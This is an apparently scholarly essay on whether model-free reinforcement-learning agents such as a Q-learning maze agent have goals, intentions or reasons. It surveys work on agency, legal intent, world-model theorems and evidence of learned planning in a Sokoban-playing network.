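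The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title of Turner's essay suggests. An agent that predicts the reward for each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward. The same training can also produce agents that pursue something that accompanied reward during training, or that follow a rule. Butlin argues that training on a reward gives an agent a standard of success. This is compatible with all three cases, and it doesn't settle whether the agent would choose reward or cheese if it could get only one.

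### Learning agents and frozen tables

A Q-learning agent that is still learning responds to its rewards in a way that a frozen table of learned values does not. Sutton and Barto's textbook, as quoted by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, describes a reinforcement-learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This could be true of an agent that is still learning, but a frozen table has no process that could increase anything. Abel and colleagues criticise their field for treating learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution. They would rather treat it as continual adaptation.

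*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It has a 75% chance of moving in the direction it chooses and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left the rest of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, its chance is 30%. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left.

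The mouse needs a way to find out that conditions have changed. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting it learn from many runs under the new conditions and looking at its choices once they have settled. The Q-learning agent passes this test if it explores, because it eventually adjusts to swapped passages. An agent that never explores may fail even if it learns under the new conditions from the start. It settles on a side by chance, so swapping the cheese and the water would not change how often it ends up going left.

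Neither a frozen table nor a thermostat passes the test by itself. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in cold rooms. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a policy as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

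Butlin disagrees about the frozen table. He prefers to start from actions, which he defines by how they came about. On this account, a Q-learning system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after its learning stops. The alternative he considers is that anything that can learn instrumental behaviour is an agent, which would make the system an agent before its first run but not after its learning stopped.

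| System | Did learning what its actions lead to shape its policy? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent before its first run | No | Yes, after enough runs |
| Q-learning agent that is learning and exploring | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen Q-table | Yes | No |
| Frozen network trained to copy another agent's moves | Only the other agent's learning did | No |
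| Minimax player that receives any new rules | No | Yes |

The middle column roughly follows Butlin's standard, and the last column follows Kenton and colleagues', applied to the system without its designers or training. Butlin supports his standard by comparing AlexNet with DQN, the network that plays Atari games. Once training has ended, each network computes a list of numbers from an image and selects the highest. He argues that because neither does much reasoning, it would be hard to explain why DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't by considering only how they choose now. This assumes that DQN is still an agent after training ends, which Kenton and colleagues deny.

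### Two identical tables

To test whether history matters, suppose a random number generator fills in a table for the maze and happens to produce 9, 3.6, 10 and 4, the same numbers as in the trained table. If each entry can be anything from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, this will happen about once in 104 million tries. A random table is much more likely to match the trained agent's behaviour, because the only choice is at A, and about half of all random tables have a higher number for Left than for Right.

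Both agents go left and eat the cheese. Only the trained agent meets Dretske's and Butlin's conditions, because the other agent's table came from a random number generator rather than from learning. Neither table meets Kenton and colleagues' definition when considered alone. When we include the tables' origins, only the trained agent meets it, because a different maze would have changed the numbers that training produced but not the ones from the random number generator.

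Butlin accepts a similar verdict about a "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that philosophers have imagined forming by chance in a swamp. Butlin thinks the replica would not immediately be an agent. This is hard to believe, because the replica could predict what eating leads to as well as the original person could. If someone told it that its lunch was poisoned, it would leave the lunch alone, as the original would.

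The verdict is easier to accept for the random table. A planner's model connects going left with the cheese, however the model came about, but nothing in a Q-table does. Only the trained agent's history makes its value of 9 an estimate of a reward that comes from the cheese. History-based views are therefore most plausible for agents that do not represent where their actions lead. But the history makes no difference to what the two agents will do, so it can't help predict whether they will go left.

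If we switch on learning in both agents, neither table changes, because the numbers are already correct for the maze. If the cheese later became worse, both tables would adjust in the same way. After a few runs, learning helps to explain why the random table still has its numbers, because it would have begun to correct any that were wrong. Butlin holds that a feature can acquire a function when its good effects cause it to persist. On that reasoning, the agent with the random table could acquire a goal through those few runs, even though none of its numbers changed.

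Butlin says that a network trained to imitate a Q-learning agent is not itself an agent, because its own training was insensitive to where actions lead. The same reasoning would seem to deny a goal to an exact copy of a trained Q-table on a second computer, since copying is just as insensitive to where actions lead. Yet few people would think that a program loses its goals when someone moves it to a new machine.

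## Can a reactive agent act intentionally or for reasons?

A person with a goal can still do things unintentionally, such as knocking over a glass while hurrying to the fridge for cheese. So even if training gives a Q-learning agent a goal, the agent may not intend anything it does. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that model-free agents can have intentions. They compare these agents to what psychologists call System 1, fast and automatic thinking, and planners to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They also warn that psychologists dispute this division, so the comparison alone does little to support their conclusion. Their case depends more on a legal philosopher's definition of intention, and on the fact that people often act intentionally without stopping to think.

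### Three clauses and a Q-table

By R. A. Duff's definition, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition resembles the belief and desire criteria that Heyes and Dickinson proposed for animals, and it doesn't mention planning.

Ashton and Franklin think that a reinforcement-learning agent could want a result if that result earns it more reward than others do. By this standard, the maze agent wants the cheese (reward 10) more than the water (reward 4). It is debatable whether the reward belongs to the agent or to its surroundings, but the second clause is a bigger problem.

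During training, the agent becomes more likely to take an action that makes a rewarded result more likely. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the agent could therefore be said to believe that the action brings about the result. But they wonder whether this is "stretching belief too far", since a model-free agent doesn't know whether the result is possible from where it is. Their doubt is justified, because the maze agent has the same value of 9 for going left whether that leads to the cheese or ends the run with a separate reward. The 9 therefore can't be a belief that going left leads to the cheese. It also doesn't show how likely any result is, since an action that ends the run is worth 9 if it always gives a reward of 9, and also if it gives 90 one time in ten and nothing otherwise.

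The 9 is at most a belief about reward. One could then say that the agent goes left because it wants reward and expects 9 from going left. But this would give it the same intention, to get reward, in everything it does. If a court asked whether a trading program intended to mislead other traders, it would learn on this account only that the program expected its order to make money.

For the third clause, Ashton and Franklin again rely on training, in which the agent's policy came to favour going left because going left made the cheese more likely. This shows that the link between Left and the cheese helped to cause the behaviour. It doesn't show that a belief in the link did, because at A the agent picks the action with the higher value, which is Left (9 rather than 3.6).

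Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call model-free agents intentional only if we consider them together with their training environment. An investigator who knew how the maze agent had trained could say that it went left to get the cheese. If someone later swapped the passages, she could say that the agent still intended to get the cheese but got the water by mistake. These descriptions are sensible, but the investigator has supplied the missing belief herself. Ashton and Franklin reply that an agent can have intent even if it can't analyse its own behaviour. That is true of a dog, which may well have beliefs it can't report, but the Q-learning agent's table doesn't contain the belief at all.

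### A test of failure

Duff offers another test. An agent intends an effect if, when it acts, it would regard the action as a failure without that effect. Ashton and Franklin suggest applying this test to agents that store values, by looking for something like disappointment. They don't work out the details, but the natural candidate is a negative temporal-difference error, which means that things have gone worse than the agent's table predicted.

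| Result of going left | Temporal-difference error | Has someone who intended to get cheese succeeded? |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches B and eats the usual cheese | 0 | Yes |
| It reaches C because the passages have changed | −5.4 on arrival | No |
| It reaches B and eats grapes that also give 10 | 0 | No |
| It reaches B and eats cheese that now gives only 6 | −4 on eating | Yes |

The test works in the first two cases but not in the last two, because the error measures missing reward rather than missing cheese. Someone who just wanted food would be happy with the grapes, and we would say she had intended to get food. But the agent's errors could never show it had intended to get cheese in particular.

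The definition of intent in Ashton's earlier paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), is harder for the Q-learning agent to meet. It sets four conditions for directly intending a result: the agent must have been able to act differently, it must be able to observe or infer the result, the action must foreseeably cause the result, and the agent must aim at the result. The maze agent meets the first two, since it could have gone right and it can tell when it is at B. But the result must be foreseeable by the agent's own estimate, and Ashton notes that model-free algorithms may not predict any outcome. Ashton and Franklin cite this definition in support of their view but leave out the requirement that the estimate be the agent's own, and with that requirement included, the definition counts against their view.

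Ashton suggests that model-free agents plan implicitly, because learning carries back information about how desirable later states are. However, this information doesn't include what those states are. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formally defines intention, also treats what an agent intends as depending partly on its beliefs about the world.

### The cook's habit

People do many things intentionally without deliberating. Schlosser's *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action* discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve its taste. She may do this out of habit while thinking about something else, but it still seems intentional. If only consciously controlled behaviour were intentional, then by one estimate Schlosser cites, only about 5% of what people do would be. Ashton and Franklin draw on this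 argument to show that an agent can act intentionally without planning at the time.

But the cook has more than a habit. Davidson requires her to have beliefs and attitudes from which she could have worked out that adding spice was desirable. Schlosser requires that she could say what she was trying to do if asked. He also requires that she either formed the habit by adding spice with a conscious intention or picked it up some other way and later endorsed it. Her habitual action then gets its intentionality from those earlier occasions.

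Schlosser contrasts this with someone who has absorbed a stereotype from the surrounding culture. Meeting a member of the stereotyped group triggers a goal of being rude, and the person pursues it without noticing. Some experiments behind such cases have been hard to replicate, but the example only needs to be possible. Schlosser is inclined to say that the rudeness is not intentional, because the person never consciously adopted the goal. The Q-learning agent is more like this person than like the cook, since it never adopted a goal of reaching the cheese before going left became routine. But unlike the agent, the person at least represents a goal and can find different ways to be rude in different situations.

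A program could meet Schlosser's requirement of consciousness, because Schlosser uses "conscious" for states that are available for reasoning, decisions and report, whatever they feel like. A planner's stored score for the cheese comes fairly close. The Q-learning agent doesn't represent the cheese as the result of going left, so it has no state of that kind to make available.

The cook can also stop when her reason for acting disappears. If she hears that her guest can't eat chilli, she can leave it out of the next stew. The maze agent goes left twice more after learning that the cheese is bad before it changes course. People don't always stop in time either. According to *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023), the sight of food can be enough to trigger a firmly established habit of eating, as with a bag of popcorn at the cinema. Someone who has decided to stop eating may reach into the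 bag again without thinking, much as the maze agent returns to the spoiled cheese. But few people would say that she took that handful intentionally, so this kind of habit doesn't support Ashton and Franklin's view.

Some psychologists doubt that human habits work this way. Hommel argues that there is no evidence that people ever act independently of intention, and proposes that people represent actions by their perceptible effects. If so, even a person's habits link actions to their results, and a Q-table does not contain that link.

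Habitual action is a more promising comparison. On a view that Felletti describes, habitual actions are intentional because the agent guides or controls them. In a larger maze, a Q-learning agent that slipped off its usual route could take the best action from wherever it landed, which looks like guidance. But a goose also corrects the sideways drift of an egg as she rolls it. If this much guidance makes an action intentional, a lot of instinctive behaviour is intentional too.

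### Acting for a reason

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, the most basic kind. He adds that systems that also search forward through a model of their environment are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* explains the argument for the second grade. A model-based system represents which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and it uses both to choose what to do. It therefore represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on them. Butlin concludes that it acts for reasons. In the maze, for a planner whose goal is cheese, the facts that Left leads to B and that B contains cheese favour going left, and the planner represents both.

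In his earlier paper, Butlin gives the example of R-Max, an algorithm that learns one table of where actions lead and another of the rewards to expect. It then calculates the results of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps. If it looked only one step ahead in the maze, it would find no reward in either direction and so no reason to prefer one. If it looked two steps ahead, it would find the cheese and go left.

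The same facts explain why the Q-learning agent goes left, because they shaped the value it learned for going left during training. So there is a reason for it to go left that helps explain its behaviour, but the agent does not represent that reason when it acts. Adding a model would not change this if the agent used the model only to train its values, as can happen in Dyna.

The Q-learning agent's value of 9 for going left is something like a satnav's recommendation, but the agent lacks a driver's grounds for trusting the recommendation and her ability to overrule it. This is a difficulty for the objection that the value is itself a reason to go left. A driver who follows her satnav has a reason to turn left even if she doesn't know where the road goes. But she believes that the satnav is usually right, and if she learned that it didn't know about a closed bridge, she could ignore its advice.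 The Q-learning agent can't use news about the cheese to question its value for going left in this way.

Dung objects that Butlin's standard for acting for reasons is too easy to meet. The brain may calculate the results of small movements in ways that the person can neither experience nor reflect on, and it seems wrong to call these calculations her reasons. Dung proposes that an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether these conditions are necessary. The beliefs must be sufficiently separate from the agent's motivation, combine with other beliefs and with different motives, and respond to new evidence. He thinks that some present or near-future model-based systems might have such beliefs. A Q-table fails the separation requirement because it merges what an action leads to with how good that is.

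According to the still more demanding view in *two kinds of purposive action*, people who act for reasons are aware of having them and know they could explain themselves. A simple planner would also fail this test, even though it chooses actions by predicting their results.

Accounts of agency differ on whether a Q-learning agent has even minimal agency. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agency requires control, and that an agent gains control by learning. His example is a program that defends against an attacker who signals each move with an arrow. The program has to learn from reward what the arrows mean, and it contains no representation of reasons or intentions. By this standard, a Q-learning agent could count as an agent. But *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what one's actions would lead to, which excludes a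 plain Q-learning agent. The minimal notion of agency in Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues' *Active Inference* (2026) also includes a world model, along with beliefs and desires. These accounts could agree on what the maze agent does and stores, and still disagree about whether that is enough to make it an agent.

### Intent in law

Whether a program can act intentionally matters in law. Ashton points out that programs can't currently commit crimes, because they are not legal persons, but that whether a program intended a harm could affect how a court judges its owner. For many harms, intent determines how serious the offence is, as with murder and manslaughter, and for others it determines whether there was an offence at all. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders in a market with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. If a program can't have intentions, its orders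 might mislead traders as much as a person's would and still not count as spoofing.

People can also be guilty of harms they did not aim at. Ashton discusses someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton expects it to matter especially for algorithms, which he thinks are more likely to cause harm as a side effect than to aim at it. But oblique intent requires knowledge of the side effect, and a Q-table contains no information about effects that don't change the agent's reward. If courts required the program itself to foresee the harm, companies could reduce their legal risk by using programs that can't foresee it.

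A court can look at the programmer's state of mind instead. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that a program had made at about 250 times the going rate after a cryptocurrency exchange lost access to its market data. The exchange argued that the trades were a mistake and that the other side should have known this. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, the court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program that set the price. A frozen Q-table that never explores also behaves this way, but no programmer chose its moves, so what the programmer knew may not reveal what those moves were for.

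Automatism is a defence for people who were unaware of what they were doing, and courts have accepted it for acts committed during sleep. Ashton and Franklin consider whether it might apply to model-free agents, which would suggest that these agents can't act intentionally. They note that provocation, where someone briefly and understandably loses control, seems closer to System 1 thinking, and that it reduces guilt without removing it. So a fast reaction is not enough to excuse someone. A planner may be no more aware of what it is doing than a Q-learning agent is, so if a lack of awareness excused the Q-learning agent, it would excuse the planner too.

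## Does wide competence force a reactive agent to model the world or plan?

The Q-learning agent in the maze doesn't need to know where its actions lead, because it has one reward to earn and one choice to make. An agent that had to play Go, or carry out whatever task someone set it, might need this knowledge. If so, every sufficiently capable agent would have the model that a Q-table lacks, and the dispute about reactive agents would concern only simple ones.

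Shimi wrote *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* after reading a passage in Sutton and Barto's textbook that compares model-free learning to habit and model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour. He suggested that Shah's notion of goal-directedness might be equivalent to model-based RL. Shah agreed that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, since they search for a course of action that brings high reward. But he thought that strong model-free game players also seem fairly goal-directed, such as OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and AlphaZero with its search switched off. Shah again treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree, though he added that some people disagree because they think intelligence and generalisation require something like search.

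AlphaZero is a doubtful example. Its network is trained to predict which moves the search will favour, so without the search it resembles a tic-tac-toe table copied from the minimax player. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are better examples, but their skill alone doesn't show how they choose their moves.

### What an agent with many goals must encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its world. The theorem covers finite worlds with fixed probabilities, where the agent has at least two actions, always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and what has happened so far.

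A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, next or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For some failure rate δ below 1, the agent must achieve every goal of depth n or less at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes, and can always come back and try again. We give it a goal that it achieves if it first steps left and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it first steps right and the door then opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its first step shows which result it treats as more likely.

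| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | First step of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |

The robot switches at k = 3. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from k and divide by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.25 for the door's true probability of 0.3. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at k = 30, and the estimate would be 0.295. An observer who repeats this for every state, action and next state gets a complete model of the world from the agent's choices alone.

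An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201. If the robot achieves such goals at least 90% as often as an optimal robot would, the estimate for the door is within about 0.05 of the true probability. The same bound holds for a robot that succeeds only 10% as often as an optimal one, if its goals involve 900 pushes. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its world if it can pursue very long goals at all. But it can remain ignorant of rare events. If the door opened on one push in 1,000, the bound for the better robot at a depth of 201 would be 0.0033, over three times the true probability.

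However, Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent must achieve its goals on the next step, even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on any single probability. If we ask for the door to be open on the next step and the robot pushes instead of pulling, we learn that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but the chance that pushing works could still be 1% or 99%.

### A table of bets

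The theorem applies to any agent that is competent enough, whatever is inside it, and this limits what "contain a world model" can mean. For the bets with 100 pushes, the robot could have a table that lists "right" for every k below 30 and "left" for every k from 30 up. An observer can work out from the switch at 30 that the door opens on about 30% of pushes. But the table doesn't store this number, and the robot couldn't use it to decide, for example, whether to take another route.

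Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. They still conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. That conclusion is true if it means that no training method can produce such an agent without giving it the information in a model, but it doesn't follow that the agent must choose by predicting outcomes. An agent could satisfy the theorem by using a table with an entry for every goal and history, like the 27-trillion-entry table that copied a planner's moves in every maze.

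Their experiments don't settle this either. They used random worlds with 20 states and five actions, and the agent learned a model from 500 to 10,000 random steps and then planned with it. With the deepest goals, the average error in the probabilities recovered from the agent fell from 0.155 after 500 steps to 0.031 after 10,000. The extraction method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But the agent was built to learn and use an explicit model, so the experiments tested the extraction method and not whether model-free training produces a model.

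Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below a half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose its first step by tossing a coin would take the better bet half the time. It would therefore succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. For example, the robot could be asked to choose between having the door open r times in a row and having it stay shut s times in a row.

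Cifuentes points out that when the theorem is extended to agents that can't see everything, an agent can meet its standard without being able to find its way anywhere. Suppose every state looks the same to the robot. It can still be perfect at these bets, because the goals have no time limit and wandering at random will eventually bring it to the door as often as necessary. It only has to know the odds and take the right first step, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned what the robot observes, it could be perfect without knowing anything about the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that penalising delay might make the result false.

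Other researchers have questioned how closely real agents fit the theorem. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally can't be competent at everything in a very large world, so it needs to model only the transitions that matter for what it does well. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that such theorems extract the model by giving the agent one known task after another. An agent that has to work out its task from its own experience must hold the relevant information in memory instead.

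### One reward and many

None of this applies to a Q-learning agent with one fixed reward. It doesn't take a goal as an input, so nobody can offer it the bets. Its policy still carries some information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an observer gains if she starts by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is best for a known reward that depends only on the state. If the world has n states (n no longer means depth) and m actions in each, she gains exactly n log₂ m bits.

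The argument relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state turns a world where one of them is best into a world where the other is best. With n states and m actions, each of the mⁿ policies is therefore best in an equal share of possible worlds. In a world with 25 states and four actions, learning the best policy provides log₂(4²⁵) = 50 bits of information about it. A full model of that world has 25 × 4 × 24 = 2,400 independent probabilities, so most of it remains unknown.

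Action values contain more information than a policy, but a single reward still leaves gaps. Write V(s′) for the highest action value in state s′. The Bellman equation then gives

Q(s,a) − r(s,a) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. If the rewards and action values are known, these probabilities are the only unknowns. One reward provides one equation for each action, which isn't enough to determine the probabilities when the action can lead to several states.

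Suppose the maze has a chute at A that drops the agent at B, at C or in an empty room, and that taking it brings no reward. When the agent is hungry, these places are worth 10, 4 and 0, and the chute is worth 5.58. Dividing by γ = 0.9 gives

10 P(B) + 4 P(C) = 6.2

The chance of landing at C could be anything from 0 to about 63%. But an agent that also gets thirsty needs a separate set of values for that state. Suppose that B is then worth 2, C is worth 10, the empty room is still worth 0 and the chute is worth 3.6. This gives a further equation:

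2 P(B) + 10 P(C) = 4

Only P(B) = 0.5 and P(C) = 0.3 satisfy both equations, which leaves 0.2 for the empty room. It takes both sets of values to determine where the chute leads.

In general, as many rewards as states are enough if their value functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If thirst had halved every value, its equation would have repeated the one for hunger. The chute needed only two rewards for three places because we knew that the probabilities added up to 1. Letcher and colleagues let the reward depend on where the agent arrives, so they use r + γV in place of γV. They prove that in some worlds with four or more states, no single reward is enough, even if we know the values for every policy and every discount factor.

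*World Value Functions* (2022) had already recovered a map in this way from an agent's values for many goals in a grid of rooms. Some of the inferred moves were wrong because the values were too inaccurate in places, but considering only neighbouring cells as possible destinations reduced these errors.

Letcher and colleagues went on to plan with the models they extracted. Their robot arm had learned only to reach four positions, but policies they trained entirely inside its extracted model did almost as well as possible on new goals, including making the joints turn at chosen speeds. They conclude that the agent has hidden abilities to generalise. It seems more accurate to say that it has hidden information, because the arm had no way to pursue a speed on its own, and the researchers had to extract the model and do the planning themselves.

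In another experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a car to certain positions on a hill and another to reach certain speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues infer that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But the extraction method may also have caused the errors the two models share.

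### Networks that learned to plan

The theorem leaves open whether an agent that learned without a model ever uses one to choose its actions. The best evidence that this can happen comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck forever, which makes it risky to act without looking ahead.

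Guez and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, tested whether a high-capacity neural network could learn to plan through ordinary model-free training, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure such as search. The network carries a memory from move to move. In the version that later researchers studied most, it also passes information through three layers three times before each move. It learns a policy and a value for each situation rather than action values, so it is not a Q-learning agent.

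*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) studies a network trained on computer-generated puzzles, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 board. A table of moves would not work, because the network constantly meets new boards. In one test, the network had to wait eight steps before its first move, which gave it 24 extra rounds of computation. The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that it grew for hard puzzles and shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time for those. The network also sometimes paces about before it settles on a course of action, apparently to gain time for computation.

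A benefit from extra time suggests planning but doesn't establish it, since other kinds of repeated computation could also improve with time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside the network. They trained probes, simple programs for reading a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They used the probes to look for information that a planner would need, such as the direction the network will later push a box off a given square.

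A network could represent its future moves without using them to choose, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans inside the network and found that they could steer its actions. They describe their results as the first evidence from inside a model-free agent, rather than just from its behaviour, that such agents can learn to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found a representation of the plan that affects behaviour and predicts moves about 50 steps ahead.

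*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how the plan forms. Some parts of the network store future moves for each square of the board. Others extend the paths these moves form, one square at a time from both ends, and backtrack when a path fails. Extending a path requires information about where a move leads, and the network's learned connections encode part of this information. The network therefore seems to have a partial model of Sokoban and to use it to choose moves, which the Q-learning agent in the maze cannot do.

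The evidence comes from one game, Sokoban, and mostly from one kind of network. Sokoban has no chance events, and the player can see the whole board. The network's layers have the same grid layout as the board, which makes it easy to extend a path from one square to the next. Such built-in assumptions may matter a lot for whether planning appears, although Guez and colleagues call them weak. Other networks could become competent at other tasks without learning to plan.

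### Training and choosing

These networks show that "model-free" is ambiguous. It can mean that an agent learned without a model or that it chooses actions without one.

| | Chooses without a model | Chooses with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without a model | Q-learning agent in the maze | Sokoban network, if the evidence above is right |
| Learned with a model | AlphaZero's network with the search switched off | AlphaZero with its search |

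Whether the evidence supports Shimi's proposal depends on what "model-based" means. He defines model-based learning as learning partly from simulated experience, which is about training. By that definition, the Sokoban network would be model-free, even though it seems to choose by looking ahead. An agent that practised in simulation and then acted from a table, without looking ahead, would be model-based. The psychologists' definition of goal-directed behaviour is about what controls the action when the agent chooses. If "model-based" also referred to choosing, the Sokoban network would support Shimi's proposal, and Shah's examples would count against it only if those programs don't look ahead in a similar way.

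### Between the Q-table and the planner

Some designs store more than a Q-table but compute less than a planner when choosing. We can compare them by their first choice at A after a change in the maze. In one test, an experimenter spoils the cheese and lets the agent taste it at B. In another, she swaps the passages and corrects the agent's record of where they lead, if it has one.

Dyna's model is a record of this kind. The agent practises with it by imagining moves and updating its Q-table as if it had made them. After the swap, imagining one trip each way brings the values of both moves to 6.3, and imagining a second trip each way changes them to 4.95 for going left and 7.65 for going right. The agent then goes right on its next visit to A, although it still chooses by looking up two numbers. If it had to choose before practising, it would go left.

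An agent that only replays its memories can adapt to the spoiled cheese but not to the swap. In its old memories, Left leads to B, so replaying them reinforces the wrong value.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, separates predictions about future states from the rewards in those states. For each state, it records how often the agent can expect to be in every other state from then on, with later visits counting for less. A version for actions is much like Yau and colleagues' belief map, except that the agent uses it to choose actions, multiplying its entries by separately stored rewards. Once the agent has learned that the cheese is worth 0, it calculates that going left is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 and going right is still worth 3.6, so it goes right immediately.

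This record depends on what the agent used to do. Suppose B also has grapes with a reward of 6, which the agent has tried but normally ignores because the cheese is better. Its record for going left includes the cheese but not the grapes. When the cheese spoils, the agent values going left at 0 and goes right for 3.6. A planner would instead go left and eat the grapes, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

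| Design | The cheese spoils | The cheese spoils, but B also has grapes | The passages swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-table | Goes left, wrongly | Goes left, rightly but by luck | Goes left, wrongly |
| Q-table with replay | Goes right after replaying its memories | Goes left, rightly | Goes left, wrongly |
| Successor representation | Goes right at once | Goes right, wrongly | Goes left, wrongly |
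| Dyna | Goes right after imagined practice | Goes left, rightly | Goes right after imagined practice |
| Planner | Goes right at once | Goes left, rightly | Goes right at once |

The successor representation also limits which new goals an agent can take on. Letcher and colleagues note that related methods work only for rewards that are weighted sums of features the agent has been tracking. A robot arm that had tracked only its positions could quickly evaluate a new combination of those positions, but not a goal about speed.

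An agent with a successor representation is hard to place in the psychologists' categories. It doesn't predict its route step by step, and a swapped passage misleads it as badly as it misleads a Q-table. But it represents separately that going left is followed by eating cheese and what the cheese is worth now, and it combines the two to choose. This comes close to Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action. The agent records only what has usually followed going left, and one could object that this isn't knowledge of what going left causes. But a person who goes to the fridge for cheese may know little more than that and still want the cheese.
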